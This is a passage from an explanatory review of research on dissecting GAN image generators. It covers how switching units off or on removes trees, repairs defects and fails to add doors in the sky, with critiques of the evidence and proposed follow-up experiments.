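4. Change the weights slightly to reduce −ACE + λ‖α‖₂, and reset any weight that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer limit.
5. Repeat with new samples. At the end, keep the 20 largest weights and set the others to zero.

The selective sampling in step 2 saves effort, since most positions in a church scene could never hold a door. It also means the object is present in about half of the samples, so ablation and insertion can contribute roughly equally to the ACE during the search. For the final measurements, the researchers ablated units over the whole image and inserted them at positions drawn evenly from the grid, so the two contributions were again unbalanced for rare objects.

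The term λ‖α‖₂ penalizes the overall size of the weights, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, the weights could all drift towards 1, since setting every unit at a position to k tends to produce the object anyway. Bau and colleagues describe the aim as finding a minimal set of units. However, this penalty shrinks weights without necessarily bringing any of them to zero, so the cut to 20 units probably narrows the set more than the penalty does.

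The group then ablated larger and larger sets of tree units in the church generator, ranked either by their optimized weights or by IoU. The optimized ranking had the stronger effect. This is unsurprising, since the weights are optimized for that effect and IoU doesn't measure it. The two rankings are also related, because the optimization starts from the IoU scores.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues went back to ranking units by IoU. They don't explain why, but they note on their project page that the later paper unifies the analysis of GANs and classifiers, and IoU works the same way for both. The change also made the ablation a better test, because units chosen for overlap might have had no effect on trees, whereas units chosen for their effect on trees are bound to have some.

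### Half the trees disappear

In the main test, Bau and colleagues zeroed the 20 units in layer4 with the highest IoU for trees. This reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 random images from the church generator. Zeroing fewer units removed fewer tree pixels. The edited images looked about as realistic as the originals, with fewer and smaller trees but the same buildings.

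If the information about trees were spread evenly over all 512 units, switching off 20 should not remove half of the trees, unless switching off any 20 damages the whole picture. The buildings stayed intact, which is evidence against general damage. The 2018 study included a control with 20 random units, but it measured image quality, not trees. However, nearly half of the tree pixels survived, so the generator must also draw trees in other ways.

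The evidence that buildings stay the same comes from example pictures. The researchers give no count of building pixels to compare with the 53.3 per cent. Such a count should rise after the edit, because the new images show walls and windows where trees had covered part of a church.

Bau and colleagues take these walls as a sign that the generator has learned a structured model of the scene and had computed more of the building than the original picture showed. But the generator may not have computed the wall behind the tree until the edit. Once the tree values were gone, layers 5 to 15 may have filled the gap from the surrounding values, much as they draw the join under a newly painted dome.

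An experiment could test whether the network already holds information about the wall behind a tree or later layers fill the wall in when the tree is removed. At the positions the tree covers, one could replace the other 492 units' values with those from a different church. If the revealed wall changed to match the second church, those units probably held the information about it. If it still matched its surroundings, later layers probably filled it in. Both explanations require the network to treat trees and walls at least partly separately, which the examples do support.

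### A window unit that many windows don't need

The result for the kitchen generator in the 2020 study was less clear. Its unit 314 matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues collected 800 generated images in which windows filled more than 5 per cent of the picture and 800 in which they did not, and recorded the unit's highest activation in each. Predicting a large window area whenever that activation exceeded 8.03 was correct 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

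If that accuracy applies to the same 1,600 images, about 350 of the predictions were wrong. Large windows often appear when the unit is inactive, so the researchers suggest that other units could also produce them.

This test shows that a large window doesn't require unit 314, so the unit can't be the only cause of windows. The unit may well help to draw the windows it accompanies, but the test doesn't show what it does when active, because nobody switched it on or off.

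### When one unit can replace another

Units that can substitute for each other are a general problem for ablation. Suppose units A and B can each produce a window, and both are active. Ablating either one alone leaves the window in place because the other still produces it. Someone who tested the units one by one would conclude that neither matters, although ablating both would remove the window. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this *overdetermination* and argues that it leads researchers to miss causes systematically, because most causal methods test only whether the effect would have occurred without the cause.

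Bau and colleagues reduced the problem by switching units in groups. The 2018 search goes further, because it adjusts all 512 weights together and can detect the effect of lowering two at once. Insertion also helps, because switching on A alone produces the window in an image where A and B are both inactive. This is a good reason to measure both halves of the ACE, as long as the two results are also reported separately. In their 2020 study of generators, Bau and colleagues measured removal for trees and insertion for doors, but not both for either object.

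The same paper also reports a more complete test on a classifier. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 per cent accuracy (chance was 50 per cent). Setting the 20 most important units in its last convolutional layer to zero lowered this to 53.5 per cent. Keeping only those 20 and setting the other 492 to zero left accuracy at 77.7 per cent. The 20 units were therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for this one decision. It would be difficult to test sufficiency the same way on a generator, because 20 tree units alone wouldn't give the later layers enough information to draw a scene.

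Mueller also warns against joining separate findings into a chain. In his example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking but not on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it. He expects such broken chains to be common in neural networks, where many paths connect one layer to another. The tree experiment covers only the step from layer4 to the picture. If someone found the layer3 units that drive the tree units, ablating them wouldn't necessarily remove any trees.

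### The same network chooses the units and counts the trees

Both the IoU scores and the 53.3 per cent depend on the same segmentation network. If it recognises trees mostly by leafy texture, the units with the highest IoU would tend to be units for that texture, and ablating them might smooth the leaves without removing the tree. The network would then count fewer tree pixels, even where a person could still see a trunk and a green crown.

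The risk is greater for the 2018 search because the program improves the weights by calculating how each one affects the segmentation network's output. It can therefore select units that change this output through some quirk of that network but barely affect the object.

The whole result is unlikely to be an error of this kind, because the example pictures show windows and masonry where the trees had been. The exact percentage is less certain. A second segmentation network, trained on other photographs, could recount the trees, or people could judge how much of each tree was gone. Human judgments would have been practical, since Bau and colleagues asked online workers to judge unit labels and the realism of repaired images in 2018.

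### Values that the generator doesn't produce itself

Setting units to zero can put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Mueller notes that researchers generally don't consider zero a principled choice unless it is the unit's default value. Zero is probably the default for tree units. But the other 492 units keep their values, and where there is a tree, those values normally occur with active tree units. The combination may therefore be unusual even if each value is ordinary.

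Inserting an object raises the same concern. The 20 units may never all have their "on" values at once in an unedited image, whether those values are the averages used in 2018 or the thresholds used in 2020.

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues described this problem in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018), within weeks of the first GAN Dissection paper. They call an edit *faithful* if every image it produces is one that the unedited generator could have made from some latent vector. An unfaithful edit may cause visible faults, for example when a large forced value saturates later units. It may also produce something new and useful, such as a familiar object against a background where it never appeared in training. An artist might want such an image, but it is harder to interpret for someone studying how the generator works.

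They also worked out when an edit is sure to be faithful. If a group of units shares no latent numbers with the rest of the layer, setting the group to any value it takes naturally gives a faithful edit. The Progressive GAN doesn't meet this condition, since its first layer mixes all 512 latent numbers into every position. A broader condition is that the group is *modular*, meaning each of its natural states can occur with each natural state of the other units. For tree units, this would require every arrangement of trees to be possible in every scene.

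Besserve and colleagues avoided invented values by copying values the network had produced, a method they called *hybridization*. They ran the generator on two latent vectors, took the values of a chosen group of units from the second run and put them into the first. The later layers then made a hybrid picture. Unlike a list of averages, the copied values are known to have occurred together, because they come from a single run.

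To find the groups, they copied one channel at a time between many pairs of images and recorded how much each pixel changed on average, which gave each channel an *influence map*. They then grouped channels with similar maps using non-negative matrix factorization, a standard method for splitting images into parts. The procedure requires no segmentation network or object names, so it also avoids using the same network to both choose and score the units.

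In models trained on celebrity faces, grouping the channels gave three groups, which mostly controlled the background, the face and the hair. In one model, the researchers repeated the grouping on overlapping subsets of channels, and more than 90 per cent of the group labels agreed. With four groups, the agreement dropped sharply. Copying the hair group from one face to another transferred the hair without visible seams. In BEGAN, a GAN that makes sharper faces, the researchers had to copy channels in two successive layers to get a noticeable effect, but image quality, measured by FID, declined only slightly.

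They obtained similar results with BigGAN, which can generate a thousand classes of image. Their hybrids included a cockerel in front of a new background, a teddy bear in a tree and a teddy bear with the colours of a koala.

These experiments support the idea that groups of channels can control parts of a picture, using values from the network's own range. They don't confirm the tree result directly, because the groups are coarse and the method finds them by where in the picture they act. Face photographs in such collections are cropped so that hair is always in much the same place, but trees can stand almost anywhere in a church scene. An influence map averages over many scenes, so it might not separate trees from buildings. Besserve and colleagues also think a single unit may be the wrong level at which to look for meaning, because the activities of many units can be closely tied.

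### Right picture, wrong route

Copying values doesn't solve the problem completely, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural values of two units fill a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Such mixtures always stay within the natural values only if those values fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, so that every combination can occur. This is essentially Besserve and colleagues' condition of modularity.

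Grant and colleagues measured three common kinds of intervention on language models, and all of them moved activations away from the network's natural range. They call a departure harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute, and *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary use but produces the expected result after the intervention.

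Their smallest example has two classes, A and B, and a final score that is positive only for class A. One unit adds its first two inputs and subtracts the other two, and is active only if the total is positive:

- For the natural inputs of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), the total is 0.
- For those of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), it is −1 and −2. The unit is therefore never active on natural inputs.
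- The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5).
- The total is now 0.5, so the unit becomes active, and it alone makes the score positive.

The network now classifies a B as an A, but it does so through a unit that no natural A activates. The result therefore doesn't prove that the network normally uses the difference between the averages to recognise A.

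The same could happen in an image generator. Setting tree units to unusually high values might produce a tree through later units that play no part in drawing ordinary trees. How much this matters depends on the claim, as Grant and colleagues stress for interventions in general. GANPaint users only need the tree to appear, but showing that the generator normally uses these units to draw trees requires more evidence.

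In the September 2026 preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen tested how easily such mistakes arise by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers. By switching the pathways off, the researchers could tell which interventions relied on them. In one task, they trained an intervention to reverse a model's choice between "he" and "she". With the three more easily detected kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of the intervention's successes came mainly through the added pathway.

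This risk applies to any method that searches for the largest effect, including the 2018 search for causal units, although that search has less freedom because it can only move existing units towards zero or k. Ranking by IoU is safer in this respect, because it doesn't optimize the effect, and a unit inactive in ordinary pictures can't have a high IoU. The units that the 2020 study switched off were active on trees before anyone intervened.

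Liu and Chen also provide some reassurance. After intervening in the unmodified models, they limited later units to their usual ranges and checked how much of the effect disappeared. At most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. But in a more constrained search in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of the successes on a grammar task failed the check.

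The check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the planted cases in which single units left their usual range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which only the combination of units was unusual. Ablating tree units may well create unusual combinations, so the low figure is little evidence about that risk, even setting aside the differences between language models and image generators.

One could repeat the tree experiment with Besserve and colleagues' method of copying values. The 20 tree units would take the values they have at the same positions in a church image without trees, instead of being set to zero. If about half of the tree pixels still disappeared, the result would not depend on the choice of zero. Limiting layers 5 to 14 to the ranges and combinations of values found in ordinary treeless pictures would then test whether the walls appear through a process the generator normally uses.

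## What can be switched off cleanly, and what resists?

Switching off units works most cleanly on visual defects, which recur in similar form in many of a generator's images. In 2018, Bau and colleagues found that some units in layer4 are highly active in images with such defects. Setting 20 of these units to zero repaired the example images and left the undamaged parts unchanged. Removing objects is less predictable. The same kind of edit erases most curtains from conference rooms but only shrinks the chairs.

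### Twenty units behind the defects

Bau and colleagues picked the defect units by eye. For each unit, they viewed the ten images, from a sample of 1,000, in which it was most active, and they flagged the units whose images had noticeable flaws. They found 20 such units among the 512 in about ten minutes.

To measure the repair, researchers generated 10,000 images in which the defect units were highly active and compared them with 50,000 photographs. Switching those units off lowered the FID, a measure of how far the generated images are from the photographs, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units instead gave 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were switched off. Online workers also made 20,000 judgments comparing edited images with the originals. They found the edited image more realistic in 72.4 per cent of cases when the defect units were off, and in 49.9 per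 cent, about what guessing would give, when random units were off.

The researchers chose these images because they strongly activate the defect units, so neither FID is the generator's overall score. The units may be nearly inactive in a typical image, in which case switching them off would change little. Other models' scores normally come from random images, so the paper's claim that this edit beats the best GANs of its time is too strong.

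The choice of images also makes the control less strict. The random units may be only weakly active in these images, so zeroing them may change less. A stricter control would use 20 unflagged units that are just as active in the same images.

*On the Units of GANs*, the talk record by Bau and colleagues, describes the same test but gives different results. The FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 for random units, and workers prefer the repaired images 79.0 per cent of the time. The record doesn't explain the difference. Both versions show the FID falling by nearly 40 per cent, so the finding looks solid, although the exact scores look less reliable.

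Bau and colleagues also tried to find the defect units automatically, using the same unit-by-unit FID they used to filter out false labels. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, ten were among the 20 that people had flagged. A random choice of 20 units would include, on average, fewer than one of the flagged units.

The other ten may not cause defects. FID scores images as a group, so a unit that is active only on an unusual kind of church could score badly even if every picture looked fine. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) gives a likely example. In one layer of a church generator, unit 134 has the fifth-worst FID of 512 units, although its images look natural.

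Tousi and colleagues also tested the automatic selection on defective images from three Progressive GANs. Switching off the chosen units improved the FID from 46.95 to 40.66 for churches and from 61.17 to 48.48 for bedrooms. For celebrity faces, it worsened the score from 36.16 to 44.37.

### Curtains go, chairs shrink

Bau and colleagues used their 2018 search to choose 20 units in the conference-room generator for each of five kinds of object, then switched off one set at a time in 1,000 random images. Most of the pixels showing people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. The result was similar for trees in church scenes, which lost 53.3 per cent of their pixels.

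How easily an object can be removed also depends on the type of scene. The researchers repeated the test for windows in five kinds of scene, choosing 20 new units for each generator. Windows were easier to remove from conference rooms than from the other scenes, where they sometimes only became smaller or fewer. Bedroom windows were as hard to remove as the tables and chairs in conference rooms.

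In some images, a painting or another similar-looking object took the window's place. Measured by pixel count, this would be a successful removal, since the segmentation network no longer detects a window, but the picture still has a framed rectangle on the wall. Perhaps the 20 units control what makes the rectangle a window, such as the daylight in it, while other units produce the frame.

Chairs can leave remnants as well. In their paper on editing photographs, Bau and colleagues show a user trying to remove every chair from a room. Setting the chair units to zero removed most of each chair but left distorted shapes resembling chair legs. These were already visible in the generator's output, so the later step that blends the edit into the photograph didn't cause them.

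The researchers attribute the remnants to incomplete *disentanglement*, meaning that the network doesn't fully separate the values for different things. Their method of choosing units could also contribute. Suppose a unit is active exactly on chair legs, and legs make up a tenth of the area of chairs. Its IoU for "chair" can't exceed 0.10, while a unit that roughly covers seats and backs might reach 0.30. Ranking units by how many chair pixels they remove would also favour the larger parts. The leg units could therefore miss the top 20 even if they draw only chair legs.

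This would be easy to check because dissection already has a class for the bottom half of each object. One could add the units that best match the bottom halves of chairs to the list and repeat the edit. If the legs disappeared and the rest of the room stayed the same, that would mean the original list had left out the units for chair legs, and that the network did keep chair legs separate.

### Did the generator never learn a room without chairs?

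In 2018, Bau and colleagues suggested that an object is harder to remove when the generator has learned that it is less optional in a scene. Chairs are part of what makes a room a conference room, so the generator can't leave them out. The researchers add that modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows, and that the generator seems to have learned this requirement.

The building-code explanation is doubtful because a code applies to rooms, while the generator learned from photographs. A photograph taken from the window side of a bedroom shows no window. In 2015, Radford and colleagues drew 52 boxes around windows in 150 generated bedrooms. Their GAN was older and made much smaller pictures, but if they boxed every window, at least 98 of those bedrooms had no visible window.

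Another possible explanation is that Bau and colleagues switched off too few units to remove some objects. They switched off 20, whereas Radford and colleagues switched off 200 channels and most of the bedroom windows disappeared. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different GANs and different layers.

One explanation for why some objects resist removal is redundancy. Several units can draw the same object, and those left on keep drawing it, as Bau and colleagues suspected for kitchen windows. If the conference-room generator has as many units for chairs as the living-room generator has for sofas (65), its chairs should shrink without vanishing, as they did.

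Another possibility is that the remaining chair information is in *mixed units*, which help to draw several things. Tousi and colleagues looked for such units in the church generator. They generated 20,000 images and, for each unit, took the 20 in which it was most active. They averaged the feature maps of those 20 images and used the generator to turn the average into one representative picture. The picture was clear for some units but blurred for others, because their 20 images had little in common. If units like these help to draw both chairs and tables, no choice of units would remove the chairs and leave the tables unchanged.

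These explanations can all be true at once. Bau and colleagues' suggestion concerns what the generator learned from the photographs, while redundancy and mixed units concern how it stores what it learned. If every training photograph shows chairs around a table, training doesn't reward the generator for keeping the two separate, so a lack of choice could produce mixed units.

Three tests would help to separate the explanations:

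1. Generate 10,000 conference rooms without any edit and count those that have no chairs. If there are several hundred, the generator has learned to draw such rooms, and the explanation based on choice is wrong in its simple form.
2. Switch off 20, 40, 80 and then 160 chair units, and count the pixels of every class each time. Do the same with random units as a control. If redundancy is the main cause, the chairs should disappear while tables, walls and floors stay. If mixed units are the cause, those should deteriorate too.
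3. Sort the LSUN bedroom photographs by whether they show a window. Train separate generators on collections in which 100, 75 and 50 per cent of the photographs do, and compare how well windows can be removed. If the generator's choice matters, removal should become easier as windows become less common.

The third test needs the most resources, but it is the only one that changes what the generator learns. The second could show that chairs and tables share units, but not why. LSUN has about three million bedroom photographs, which should be enough for all three collections.

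### What it costs to switch off more units

Nobody seems to have run the second test on chairs, but Tousi and colleagues ran a similar one on defects. They first labelled images from three Progressive GANs and found defects in 17 per cent of the church images, 39 per cent of the celebrity faces and 41 per cent of the bedrooms. On the faces, the discriminator's scores for normal and defective images overlapped too much to separate them, even though it had learned to tell generated images from photographs.

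The researchers therefore trained a classifier on 2,000 images they had labelled by hand. They marked the defective regions with GradCAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's decision. A unit's *defective score* is its IoU with these regions, averaged over the defective images. This is dissection with "defect" as the class, except that the regions show what influenced the classifier and may not follow the edges of a flaw.

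When Tousi and colleagues switched off the 20 highest-scoring units in one layer, a dark shadow disappeared from a church picture, and normal images hardly changed. The same edit didn't repair a hole in another church or an error in the texture of a wall. They found that several units share each type of defect and that the top 20 had missed some of the texture units. When they selected 15 texture units by hand and switched those off, the texture error disappeared.

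Switching off more units also does more damage. In one example, a stain in the top right corner of a church picture shrank as the researchers switched off more units, but the trees and the church deteriorated too. FID scores for all three generators worsened at an increasing rate as more units were switched off, which shows that the damage wasn't limited to this picture.

### Turning units down instead of off

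To limit the damage, Tousi and colleagues developed *sequential correction*, which weakens units in several layers instead of silencing them in one. For each selected unit, it multiplies the whole feature map h by a factor below 1:

h_new = λ(1 − DS) × h

DS is the unit's defective score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is a constant set to 0.9. If a unit has a score of 0.6 and an activation of 5, its new activation is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.8. A score of 1 reduces the activation to zero, as in ordinary ablation, while units with lower scores keep part of their activation.

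The program does this for the highest-scoring 20 per cent of units in each early layer, up to layer 6 in the paper's numbering. In a layer of 512 units, that is about 100. Each layer works from values the program has already weakened in the previous layer, so the correction builds up gradually. Continuing into later layers made the results worse. In the face generator, the FID rose sharply when the correction extended to layer 9 or 12.

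The table shows the FID for 1,000 defective images from each generator, with 1,000 normal generated images for comparison.

| | Churches | Bedrooms | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective images, unedited | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Units with the worst FID off | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Units with the highest defective scores off | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |
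| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 40.71 | 34.71 |
| Normal images, unedited | 22.37 | 29.15 | 29.80 |

Sequential correction has the best score for every generator. It closes 94 per cent of the gap between defective and normal images for churches, 64 per cent for bedrooms, but only 23 per cent for faces. In this test, unlike the 2018 one, switching off random units made the images about six points worse, possibly because Tousi and colleagues switched off more of them.

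When raters relabelled 500 corrected images from each generator, they judged as normal 54.5 per cent of the churches, 46.8 per cent of the bedrooms and 53.0 per cent of the faces. Nearly half of the churches still had visible defects, even though their FID almost matched that of normal images. For faces, the FID hardly changed, yet raters said that 96 per cent of the images had improved. FID compares whole collections of images, so it may not show whether a particular flaw has gone. But asking raters whether a corrected image was better than the original may have encouraged them to say yes.

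Sequential correction has side effects too. It removed the glasses or sunglasses from some faces when the flaw was in the background. In one church picture it repaired the door but changed the building's structure, and in one portrait it removed stains but turned the head. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to associate glasses with defects. It also attributes the side effects to the averaging in the defective score, because a unit that usually contributes to flaws may do something useful in a particular image.

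One remedy is to weaken the units only within each image's GradCAM regions. In the paper's examples, this left more of the surrounding picture unchanged. But it requires running the classifier on every image, so the correction is no longer a fixed change to the generator.

Tousi and colleagues had difficulty obtaining a fixed list of units for two newer GANs, so they used the image-by-image regions from the start. FID improved from 117.91 to 113.08 for Karras and colleagues' StyleGAN2, and from 145.15 to 143.85 for U-net GAN. These gains are small, and FID is too unstable with only 100 images per model to show much.

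### Switching off what is rarely active

In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) look for defects without a classifier or labelled regions. They suspect that a generator uses its rarely active values for unusual details, which often come out badly, and its frequently active values for the basic structure of a picture.

They use "neuron" to mean one channel at one grid position, not a whole channel. They ran each generator on 30,000 latent vectors and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. To correct an image, the program goes through chosen early layers in order and zeroes the neurons that are active in that image but were rarely active across the 30,000 samples. As in sequential correction, each layer works from the altered output of the one before.

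In examples from StyleGAN2, removing the rarely active neurons removed distorted hands from pictures of faces and watermarks from pictures of cats and churches. Removing the frequently active neurons destroyed the shapes of the faces but left some odd details in place.

The researchers labelled 10,000 StyleGAN2 faces by hand and found defects in about 1,300. Before any edit, the FID of these defective images against 10,000 photographs was 48.9. The table gives the FID after several edits, with layers numbered as in the paper.

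| Active neurons set to zero | Layer 0 | Layers 0, 1 | Layers 0, 1, 3 | Layers 0, 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in up to 10% of images | 48.7 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 38.3 |
| Active in up to 30% | 44.9 | 35.6 | **29.6** | 39.2 |
| Active in up to 50% | 36.3 | 30.9 | 38.5 | 56.7 |
| Active in up to 70% | 240.8 | 233.3 | 277.7 | 342.5 |
| Random 30% of active neurons | 43.5 | 52.4 | 178.0 | 226.7 |

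The best result, 29.6, comes from removing neurons with rates of up to 30 per cent in three layers. Extending the edit to a fourth layer loses about half of the improvement, and raising the limit to 70 per cent ruins the images even if the edit covers only the first layer. The edit therefore helps only within a fairly narrow range of settings. The researchers chose the best setting by testing 24 combinations of layers and limits on the same images they used for the reported results, so 29.6 is probably a little optimistic.

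The random control is less convincing than the contrast between 29.6 and 178.0 suggests. It always removes 30 per cent of the active neurons, while the low-rate neurons may make up a smaller share, since each is active in at most 30 per cent of images. Some of the extra damage could therefore come from removing more neurons. In layer 0 alone, removing random neurons improves the FID to 43.5, slightly better than the 44.9 from removing neurons with rates of up to 30 per cent. Choosing by rate helps mainly in the later layers. In layer 3 alone, it gives an FID of 31.9, compared with 55.4 for random neurons.

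Choi and colleagues expect their method to work better on aligned images, such as portraits cropped so that every face is in the same place. In these images, a rarely active neuron probably indicates something unusual. In a church scene, a neuron may be rarely active because trees seldom stand at that position, and switching it off could erase a normal tree.

The rarely active neurons also contribute to variety. For each of six models, the researchers generated 50,000 images and compared the 2,000 in which the most of these neurons were active with the 2,000 in which the fewest were. They measured precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generated ones resemble. In the Progressive GAN for churches, the images with the most of these neurons active had a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.36, while those with the fewest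 had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.19. In all six models, images with more of these neurons active were less realistic but more varied.

This may be another reason why correction sometimes removes glasses, which most people in portraits don't wear. But the comparison used unedited images, so it doesn't show how much variety the correction removes. Measuring recall on random images instead of defective ones, before and after the edit, would show how many unusual but well-drawn details disappear along with the flaws.

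## Why do door units produce no door in the sky?

How well an edit removes an object depends on the kind of object and scene, but adding an object depends much more on the exact location. Turning on the 20 door units in the church generator can add a door to a blank wall, but setting the same units to the same values in the sky above the roof has almost no effect.

### The same edit in 640,000 places

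In 2018, Bau and colleagues switched on the door units at one grid position at a time and sorted the results by what the picture had shown there before. Most positions gained no door. Doors appeared only on buildings, particularly where there was already a window or some brickwork, and never in the sky or on trees.

Bau and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in 2020. They tried all 64 positions in each of 10,000 images, for a total of 640,000 insertions, and counted the new door pixels with the segmentation network. Again, windows were the best places for a door, and it was "nearly impossible" to add one in trees or sky. The paper shows four insertions that used identical values. Three produced doors that suited the building in size, style and location, while the fourth, on a tree, produced nothing.

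The two studies chose their 20 units by different rules and used different "on" values, so the pattern probably doesn't come from one unlucky list of units or one badly chosen value. However, both lists favour doors in ordinary places. The 2018 search only used positions where a door was present or could appear, so it never tested whether a unit helped produce a door in an impossible place. The 2020 list is based on doors in unedited pictures, which are nearly always in walls.

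Windows score high because a window already has a frame and a wall around it, so the picture needs only a small change to show a door. The segmentation network may inflate this score, since making a window slightly taller could be enough to change its label from "window" to "door".

### Following the edit through the later layers

The edit is the same everywhere, so the difference in results must arise in the later layers, between layer4 and the final image. In 2018, Bau and colleagues traced door insertions through these layers and measured each unit's change relative to the average size of its activations. A change of 0.1 therefore counts as 20 per cent for a unit that averages 0.5, but 2.5 per cent for one that averages 4.

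The average change peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, the last layer before the colours, it was larger for insertions near a building than for those near trees or sky. The researchers also plotted the insertions that visibly changed the picture separately from those that didn't.

The growth in the average change up to layer 12 may be partly due to the edit spreading, from 1.6 per cent of the grid at layer 4 to as much as 35 per cent. If the average covers the whole grid, this spread could raise it more than twentyfold even if the change at each affected position stayed the same size.

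The comparison at layer 14 also adds little, because only one step separates this layer from the finished picture. An insertion that draws a visible door has to change the layer's output considerably, so the weaker effect near sky largely repeats the finding that no door appears there. The first layer at which successful and unsuccessful insertions differ would be more useful to know, because the surroundings must have affected the insertion by then.

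In their 2019 talk record, Bau and colleagues describe the door as "vetoed by later layers". The measurements fit a gradual weakening equally well, since the effect near sky is smaller but not absent. The measurements also show how much the activations change but not what that change does to the image, so a faint door and a slight shift in the colour of the sky could give the same figure.

The 2018 paper ends with two open questions: why a door can't be inserted in the sky, and how the generator suppresses the signal in its later layers. The talk record repeats both.

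### How the surroundings could weaken the edit

A convolution only multiplies and adds, so on its own it would pass on the same change wherever the user switched on the door units. The surroundings can affect that change only through the network's nonlinear steps, such as the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers to a fifth of their size.

Suppose that switching on the door units adds 3 to the sum computed by some unit in layer 5. The numbers in this table are invented:

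| | Sum before | Sum after | Output before | Output after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a wall | −1 | 2 | −0.2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| In the sky | −6 | −3 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The edit adds the same amount in both places, but its effect in the sky is only about a quarter as large. Layers 6 to 14 can weaken it further in the same way.

The other step is *pixelwise normalization*, which rescales all the values at a position to a standard overall size. If the other units at that position have large values, the 20 door units make up a smaller share of the total and have less influence on the next layer.

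In the table, the sum of −6 comes from values that the edit did not change, in the other 492 units at that position and in all the units at neighboring positions. These values are still typical of sky, and the weights of layer 5 turn them into a strongly negative number.

The generator may have learned a rule about where doors belong, and the remaining units may still indicate sky. These two explanations are compatible because the rule could be in the weights, with the remaining units supplying the condition that triggers it. In MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* (2020), Bau similarly compared the missing doors to an "if" statement in a program.

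### Did training teach the generator to suppress such doors?

In 2020, Bau and colleagues concluded that the generator had learned a structure that prevents nonsensical pictures, such as a door in the sky. The experiments show that such doors don't appear, but it is less clear that training taught the later layers to suppress them.

The training photographs contain no doors in the sky, so the discriminator would probably have penalized a generator that drew one. But training adjusts the later layers only for the values they receive. If layers 1 to 4 never activated the door units in the sky, training never taught the later layers to remove a misplaced door. They may have learned only to draw sky from values that indicate sky, and 20 unexpected values may be too few to change what they draw.

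One could check whether the later layers routinely suppress doors in the sky by recording the door units' activations at sky positions in thousands of unedited images. If the units were often quite active there and no door appeared, the later layers must be suppressing them. If the units were almost never active, the suppression would more likely be a side effect of how the generator draws sky, and the earlier layers would be the ones that had learned where doors belong. Ideally, one would also record these activations during training, because the finished generator may no longer make mistakes it once had to correct.

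### The other units at the position, or the neighbours?

Bau and colleagues note that setting all 512 units at a position to k strongly tends to produce the object. This overwrites the values that indicate sky as well as those of the door units. If a door then appeared in the sky, the other 492 units would probably be the reason that changing only the door units fails.

The remark gives no figures and doesn't mention sky. The search for causal units also required checking which positions without a door would gain one under this treatment, so the treatment presumably doesn't work everywhere. Because k is the average activation where doors occur, setting all 512 units to k also introduces values associated with the surrounding wall. The result might be a door in a small piece of wall floating above the church.

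In a later experiment, described in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) kept a small patch of a layer's values and set everything around it to zero. The generator usually drew the same object as in the full picture, and this worked well from layer 4 onwards in the Progressive GAN. An object at layer 4 therefore doesn't seem to need much support from neighbouring positions, which makes it less likely that the surrounding sky alone prevents a door.

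Still, the isolated patches came from ordinary pictures, so their units had consistent values, and their surroundings were blank. When door units are switched on in the sky, the other 492 units at that position don't fit a door, and the neighbouring positions indicate sky. The experiment doesn't show what happens when values conflict like this.

### Is the edit simply too weak?

Twenty units at one position are a small part of the layer, but that doesn't by itself explain why no door appears in the sky, because the same 20 units are enough to produce one on a wall. An edit can even replace an existing object when the new one suits the place. For example, when the user painted a dome, the steeple disappeared, though that user may have painted over several positions.

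It is hard to tell whether the edit is too weak or the other units suppress the door, because a large enough increase can outweigh a negative sum. In the table's example, adding 12 instead of 3 would bring the sky's sum from −6 to 6. If stronger settings produced a recognisable door, it would be fair to call the original edit too weak. If they produced only a smear, the door would probably also need something from the other units. A door forced by very high values would still reveal little about how the generator normally works.

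A better test would switch on the 20 door units at a sky position, at the same strength as before, and also set the 20 units that best match sky to zero there. If doors began to appear, the sky units had been suppressing them. As a control, one could set 20 random units to zero instead. The same experiment would work in trees with the tree units.

### Could the segmentation network have missed the doors?

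The fourth possibility is that doors do appear in the sky but the segmentation network fails to recognise them. The network is less reliable on images unlike its training photographs, and a door surrounded by clouds is one such image. It might label the door as part of a building or as sky, and the researchers would then count no door where there was one.

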